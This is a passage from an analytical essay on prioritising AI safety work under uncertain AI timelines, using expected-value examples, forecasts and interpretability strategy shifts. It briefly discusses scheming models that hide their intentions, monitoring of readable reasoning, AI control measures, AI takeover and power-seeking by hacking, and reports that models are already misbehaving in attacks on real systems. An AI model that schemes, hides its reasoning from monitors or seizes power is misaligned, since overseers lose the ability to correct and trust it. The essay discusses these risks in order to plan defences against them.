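The pace of progress can also change while the company is building the safeguard. Suppose the company sets a ninefold margin because effective compute is growing ninefold a year, but the pace doubles after six months. Its models use up a factor of 3 of the margin in the first six months and the remaining factor of 3 in the next three months. The dangerous ability arrives after nine months instead of twelve, and in the worst case the safeguard is three months late. The company therefore has to forecast the pace over the whole building period to set the margin.

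These figures depend on the assumption that ability rises smoothly with effective compute, but a model may gain a dangerous skill suddenly, or a user may bring it out with better tools. In 2024, Anthropic replaced its sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further progress would affect its models, because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to support a precise figure. That is understandable, but informal estimates are harder for outsiders to check. A company could publish a rough margin with the assumptions behind it, and change it when the evidence improves.

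Shortening the preparation time may help more than refining the margin. At the faster pace, cutting the total from 12 months to 6 lowers the necessary margin from 81× to 9×. The company could do part of the work in advance, such as designing the safeguard and training staff. Testing monthly instead of every three months would cut the total to 10 months and the margin to about 39×.

### Adding a backstop date

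A margin doesn't help if the tests never detect the approaching danger. The company could therefore also set a date to start building the safeguard even without a warning.

Suppose forecasters give a 5% chance that the dangerous ability will arrive before July 2028. If the company starts its nine-month project by October 2027, the safeguard will be ready by July, and the chance that the ability arrives before the safeguard is at most 5%, even if the tests never give a warning.

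Suppose also that the tests give enough warning four times out of five. If the ability is certain to arrive eventually, relying on the tests alone leaves a 20% chance that the safeguard will be late. Relying on the date alone leaves a 5% chance. Using both, with work starting at the warning or in October 2027, whichever comes first, leaves a 1% chance if the two kinds of failure are independent:

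0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01

The two failures probably aren't independent, because unexpectedly fast progress makes an early arrival more likely and also makes tests go out of date sooner. The true chance of both happening could therefore be closer to 5% than to 1%, but the combined rule is still at least as safe as either part alone.

The backstop wastes some money if the ability arrives much later than expected, because the company will have built the safeguard early. Before October 2027, the company could review new forecasts and decide whether to move the date. It should require stronger evidence to postpone the work than to bring it forward, because starting too late could leave a dangerous model without protection, which is worse than wasting some money.

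## Choosing safety work when the arrival date is uncertain

A backstop date helps a company that already knows which safeguard it wants to build. Funders and researchers first have to choose between projects that would be ready at different times, and which project looks best can depend on the arrival date they assume.

### Two projects with different deadlines

Suppose project A will be ready in two years and will cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. Project B will take eight years and cut the risk by five points. Neither does any good if dangerous AI arrives before it is ready. A funder gives a 20% chance that the AI arrives within two years, 40% that it arrives between two and eight years from now, and 40% that it arrives later. A will be ready in time with a probability of 80%, and B with a probability of 40%:

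A: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points

B: 0.4 × 5 = 2 points

B is worth two and a half times as much, even though it will probably come too late.

A funder who looks only five years ahead would choose A instead. B isn't ready by then, so it scores nothing. A gets credit only if the AI arrives between the second and fifth years. If the 40% is spread evenly over its six years, that chance is 20%, and A scores 0.2 points, a quarter of its full value.

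Changing the odds can also reverse the ranking:

| Arrival within 2 years | Between 2 and 8 years | After 8 years | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 64% | 16% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the chance of arrival within two years is three times as high as in the first, but B is still the better project. Both projects fail if AI arrives that soon, so that possibility gives no reason to prefer either. The choice depends on the chance of a late arrival if AI doesn't arrive in the first two years, and B is better whenever that chance is above 20%. Someone who is 60% sure that AI will arrive within two years should look for a project that takes months.

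The comparison doesn't account for B occupying a team for eight years. If the same team could finish four two-year projects as good as A in that time, they would be worth 2.4 points in total, more than B. So the case for slow work depends on good quick projects running out, or on the slow project achieving something that no series of quick ones could.

### Planning for an early arrival

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argues that an early arrival is worth planning for even if it isn't the most likely outcome. In his view, if people give more than a 10% chance to AI replacing a top researcher at a leading AI company by 2027, somebody should have a plan for it. His own median was 2027.

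The plan assumes that a company will accept no more than a three-month delay, that governments won't change much, and that researchers will have only improved versions of the tools they already have. This rules out most slow projects from the start. Two goals remain as the minimum:

- By the time AI can replace a top researcher, the company must protect its model's weights to at least level 4 on RAND's five-level security scale.
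- The first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be successfully *scheming*, which means secretly working towards goals of its own.

To reach the second goal, Hobbhahn would try hard to keep models reasoning in readable words, even at up to five times the cost in high-stakes uses. Companies would monitor that reasoning closely and build controls that work even if a model is hiding its intentions. Hobbhahn compares the plan to asking for brakes on a car before anyone has thought about seatbelts or airbags.

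The strongest reason to favour such work is that fewer people will be ready if AI arrives early, so each project makes more difference. We can add this to the example. Suppose A cuts the risk by more than one point if AI arrives between two and eight years from now, because little else is in place, but still by one point if AI arrives later. A then equals B if it cuts the risk by four points in the earlier period:

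0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2

A fourfold advantage is large but not absurd for a field with few workers.

Hobbhahn's plan also weakens the case for B because it relies on the first trustworthy AI researchers to do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year. If they can, people don't need to spend eight years on B now, because AI will do it faster later. But if there is only an even chance of this working, B keeps half its value, or one point, which is still more than A's original 0.8. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether to count on automated safety research.

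An early arrival date doesn't by itself determine what people should work on. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post points out that the plan leaves out governments, and that someone who expected the same dates but thought governments might step in would work on very different things, such as oversight and reducing the race between companies. Another commenter says that some theorists have no plan for an early arrival because they assume that "in short timelines, we die". Anyone who believes that should focus on later dates, where their work could still help. The argument for working on early arrival therefore depends on early disasters being preventable as well as neglected.

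Some of the work in a plan for an early arrival date is also slow. Hobbhahn had wanted level 4 on the security scale by roughly 2027, but in August 2026 the AI Futures Project doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached even level 3, because neither was secure against current AI agents.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project is the best-known group of forecasters who expect an early arrival. In April 2025, some of its members published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within about three years. The co-authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. Readers often mistook 2027 for the date the co-authors expected. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander suggested that readers treat the story as about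 an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

The group has revised its dates several times since then:

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Start of an intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median is 2028 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | New model gives a date 3–5 years later than the old model |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
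| August 2026 | Full automation of coding | Halstead gives 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors think it will probably arrive in 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | The authors give between 35% and 65% before 2028 |

Coding counts as fully automated when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

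The AI Futures Project moved the dates later in *AI Futures Model* (2025) and earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The change in November was much larger. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes it mainly to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and calculates that AI itself was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the model of Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

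Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The dates are probably less certain than this narrow range suggests. Several of the methods rely on the same evidence, such as METR's estimate or Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity, and METR's estimate was itself very uncertain.

These forecasts also can't be used directly in a calculation like the one for A and B. Since August, the group has forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as technology allows, and its November post calls for companies and governments to slow it down. Somebody choosing a project has to allow for the chance of a slowdown, which would give slow projects more time to finish.

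Even someone who shared the forecast of Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, in March 2026 should have preferred the slow project, B. *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord's essay from that month, breaks down this forecast by presidential term. Kokotajlo gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving before January 2029, 35% in the following term, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later still. If we start project B at the end of 2026, it will be ready halfway through the third of those periods, and so has about a 30% chance of being in time. That makes it worth about 1.5 points, compared with 0.7 for A.

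The November forecast could change that. Suppose someone at the top of its range gives a 75% chance of arrival by the end of 2028 and only a 3% chance of arrival after 2034. A is then worth 0.25 points and B 0.15. If they instead give a 6% chance of arrival after 2034, B is worth 0.3 and is again the better choice. I doubt anyone can tell a 3% chance from a 6% one in this case, and both projects have lost most of their value either way. For someone with these beliefs, the better options are work that produces benefits within months and efforts to slow AI down.

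### Spreading work over many dates

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people shouldn't choose between early and late dates. Well-informed experts still disagree, so anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that many equally capable people are wrong. Individual experts' forecasts are also broad. In the version of Kokotajlo's forecast that Ord describes, the range for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, with a 1 in 5 chance that the true date falls outside it. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 years to 100 years.

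Ord thinks governments, universities and charities should do much more to prepare for the AI to arrive early. He compares a government that picks the most convenient date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for better evidence doesn't help, since the uncertainty will probably last until the AI is nearly here. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety may have gone too far, and are counting on an early date instead of guarding against the chance of one.

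Slow projects can achieve a great deal if there is time for them. In 2009, Ord helped found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and he estimates that they have done thousands of times as much good as he could have done alone. About ten years ago, he didn't know what a colleague meant by "AI governance", which is now a field with hundreds of specialists. But both examples are successes, and a fair estimate would also count the organisations and fields that started around the same time and failed.

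Ord also works through the decision to write a book. A book takes about five years from the first plan to have much influence. He gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. He once thought there was no time for another book, but now thinks he overestimated the strength of that argument. The interview summary *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists a related mistake, choosing the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that does the most good.

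The book looks less valuable under the AI Futures Project's November forecast. If AI that can do all white-collar work has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, a book that takes five years to write keeps at most 35–65% of its value. The low end of that range is less than half of what Ord calculated. A writer who thinks the book would do three times as much good as their next best option should still write it, but one who thinks it would do only slightly more good should not.

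Ord accepts that early work has an advantage because so few people are doing it now, and says this sometimes matters more than the chance that a slow project will be late. He guesses that if someone's best option would normally take five to ten years to produce results, it stays their best option about half the time after they allow for both effects. This rough estimate doesn't support a rule that excludes anything slower than three years. The best choice also depends on a person's skills. Someone good at building institutions can work on a slow project while someone good at testing models works on a quick one, as long as the field as a whole covers both.

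In an August interview with Wiblin, Ord still gave 2038 as his median, though he said he couldn't rule out an arrival within nine months. METR's report came out three months later.

### Expecting decades of gradual change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a single arrival date. By "normal," they mean that people should expect AI to change the world in the way earlier general-purpose technologies did, and should treat it accordingly. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be small.

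The argument depends on what happens after an invention. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, uses law firms to illustrate the stages. Building a better language model is *invention*, turning it into a legal research tool is *innovation*, and persuading law firms to use the tool widely is *diffusion*. Most of the progress so far has been invention. Diffusion depends on people and institutions, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to stay slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to occur "over decades".

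In the example, project B is worthless if it is late, because there is only one moment of danger. If harm instead builds up over decades, a safeguard that is ready in eight years still protects people in every later year. People can also learn from early accidents, as they did with cars and aircraft, so they don't need to have every safeguard ready before the first one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also favour different projects. According to an online summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, they would put resilience ahead of restricting powerful AI to a few hands, because restriction would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They prefer safeguards such as auditing, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and giving each system only the access it needs. In his slides, Narayanan writes of catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track".

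When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people found it disappointing, and interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls this strange. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how reliable someone's evidence was to begin with if an update to one product changes their view of where AI is going. They could ask the same about anyone who changed their dates in November because of METR's report, but that report drew on a year of internal data, which is much better evidence than the reception of a single product.

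The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim about slow adoption. It describes how the owners of a hugely influential website released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and abused people for hours. They briefly took it down, and after it came back, millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The episode shows that companies can be reckless and that users forgive them quickly, but it is weaker evidence about hospitals or power stations, where regulators and insurers have more say.

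A bigger problem for the gradual view is that an AI company can use a new model for its own AI research on the day the model finishes training, without persuading any other business to adopt it. If the main danger comes from AI that speeds up its own development, slow adoption elsewhere may give people little protection. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to reply that even a much smarter AI can't do great harm until people give it power, and the summary lists the distinction between intelligence and power among their main points. They and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about whether that is true of AI that can gain power by hacking.

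### Two interpretability teams change course

*Interpretability* researchers study what happens inside an AI model to explain its behaviour. For years, Anthropic's team mainly aimed to understand models completely by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new ways of describing how models think.

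Lindsey doesn't cite the date of AGI as a reason for the change. Models are already misbehaving, including in attacks on real computer systems, and the company needs to find out why. Reading what a model writes is also becoming a less reliable way to supervise it. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Tools for examining a model's internals could make up for this. Explaining completely how models work has also proved difficult, which would make the old project less attractive no matter when AGI arrives.

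Even so, 18 months may be too long. A project that starts now and takes that long will be ready in June 2028. On the AI Futures Project's November forecast, there is at least a 35–65% chance that AI capable of all white-collar work will arrive before then if nobody slows down.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. Its post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced a move from fully reverse-engineering models to solving problems that block AGI from going well, with regular tests of whether the work is useful. A commenter objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that nobody can say in advance how they will help. The commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years.

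The objection has some force because both teams moved in the same direction. Each may have made the right choice for itself, but the field could still end up with too few people trying to understand models completely. But Newton and Darwin had no deadline. If AI arrives in 2028, a discovery made in 2040 would come too late to help, unless AI researchers can finish the work much sooner.

### What 59 safety leaders would fund

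In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, asked attendees when they expected AGI and what their priorities were. Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public. The median respondent put a 25% chance on human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. AGI meant AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical jobs, better and more cheaply than people. The median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The median date for a 25% chance was 2030, among the 48 people who also gave one. Some respondents said their dates would be earlier for office work alone.

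Respondents then said whether people working on existential risk should put more or less into each problem, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

| Problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| People using AI to seize power | +0.78 |
| Making the long-run future better, beyond avoiding disaster | +0.51 |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

The last result, which is surprising in a group this worried about AI, averages over a split by expected arrival date. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on work on misaligned AI, while those with later dates leaned clearly towards spending less. This fits the idea that an early arrival leaves less time to solve the technical problem. It could also reflect a general difference in outlook, since people with earlier dates tended to see somewhat more risk (a weak correlation of −0.25).

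Respondents also chose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, campaigns aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14. Much, but not all, of the favoured work takes years. One respondent wanted to prepare for a frightening but survivable AI accident so that it would lead to a strong response. That preparation would be useful whether the accident came next year or in 2035.

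Respondents said what they wanted to add, so their answers don't mean that technical research matters less than advocacy. Some may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one problem means less for another, while others voted for more of nearly everything. The sample is also narrow. A critic complained that the organisers had invited people with similar views and given them memos, which were widely read, promoting work on human power grabs. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The survey also took place nine months before METR's report, and some of the dates may well have changed since.

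### The cost of being wrong

If people plan for a late date and AI arrives early, they will have nothing ready and may get no second chance. Planning for an early date is easier to recover from, because people can still start the slow projects if AI arrives late, although they will have lost some years. That is a good reason to do some quick work first, even when a slow project is worth more.

Suppose one team can do both A and B, but only in turn, and their effects add up. The team's second project will be ready in year ten, and the chance that AI arrives after that is 35%:

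A first: 0.8 × 1 + 0.35 × 5 = 2.55 points

B first: 0.4 × 5 + 0.35 × 1 = 2.35 points

The team should start with A, because delaying B by two years loses only 0.25 points. If AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving between the eighth and tenth years, the loss would be large enough that the team should start with B.

A team that does quick projects first may never start the slow one. If its members believe every year that AI is two years away, they will always find another quick project to do. The team can guard against this by deciding in advance when to start the slow project, or by giving it to different people now.

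People who plan only for an early date can also damage their position if AI comes late. Ord worries that many people heard *AI 2027* as a firm prediction and will dismiss everyone connected with it if 2027 passes uneventfully. Advocates might also give up some of their principles to win over the companies and politicians who are powerful now, only for others to hold that power by 2035. Work that depends on the details of today's models may also become obsolete, given that large language models did not exist nine years before Ord's essay.

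### Work that helps whenever AI arrives

Some projects are worth doing on almost any forecast. Hobbhahn, who expected AI to replace top researchers by 2027, made keeping AI reasoning readable the top priority. Ord, whose median forecast is 2038, told Wiblin that research which makes AI reasoning unreadable in exchange for a real gain in ability could be among the most harmful ever done. He would ban such systems today. The two agree because readable reasoning already provides protection, and people only have to avoid losing it. But Lindsey's evidence suggests that they are already losing it, so the chance to preserve it may not last long.

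Secure model weights, emergency plans and tested ways to shut a system down are useful for most arrival dates. The AI Futures Project plans for more than one date. In July 2026, its members published Plan A, a year-by-year proposal that runs to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presents it as a minimum standard that voters can use to judge what politicians offer.

But few projects are completely neutral. Strict secrecy around the most powerful models protects them from theft, but it could also help a small group seize power, a danger that 73% of the summit's respondents thought should get more resources. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to keeping AI in a few hands for the same reason.

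A funder can also ask a slow project to deliver something early. Suppose the team behind B can produce one of its five points of risk reduction after two years and the other four after eight. The project is then worth:

0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.4 points

That is 0.4 points more than before, with the same final result. Early delivery would be worthwhile even if it made the whole project less effective, as long as the total reduction stayed above four points. For research on understanding models, this might mean releasing a rough monitoring tool in 2028 while the longer study continues.
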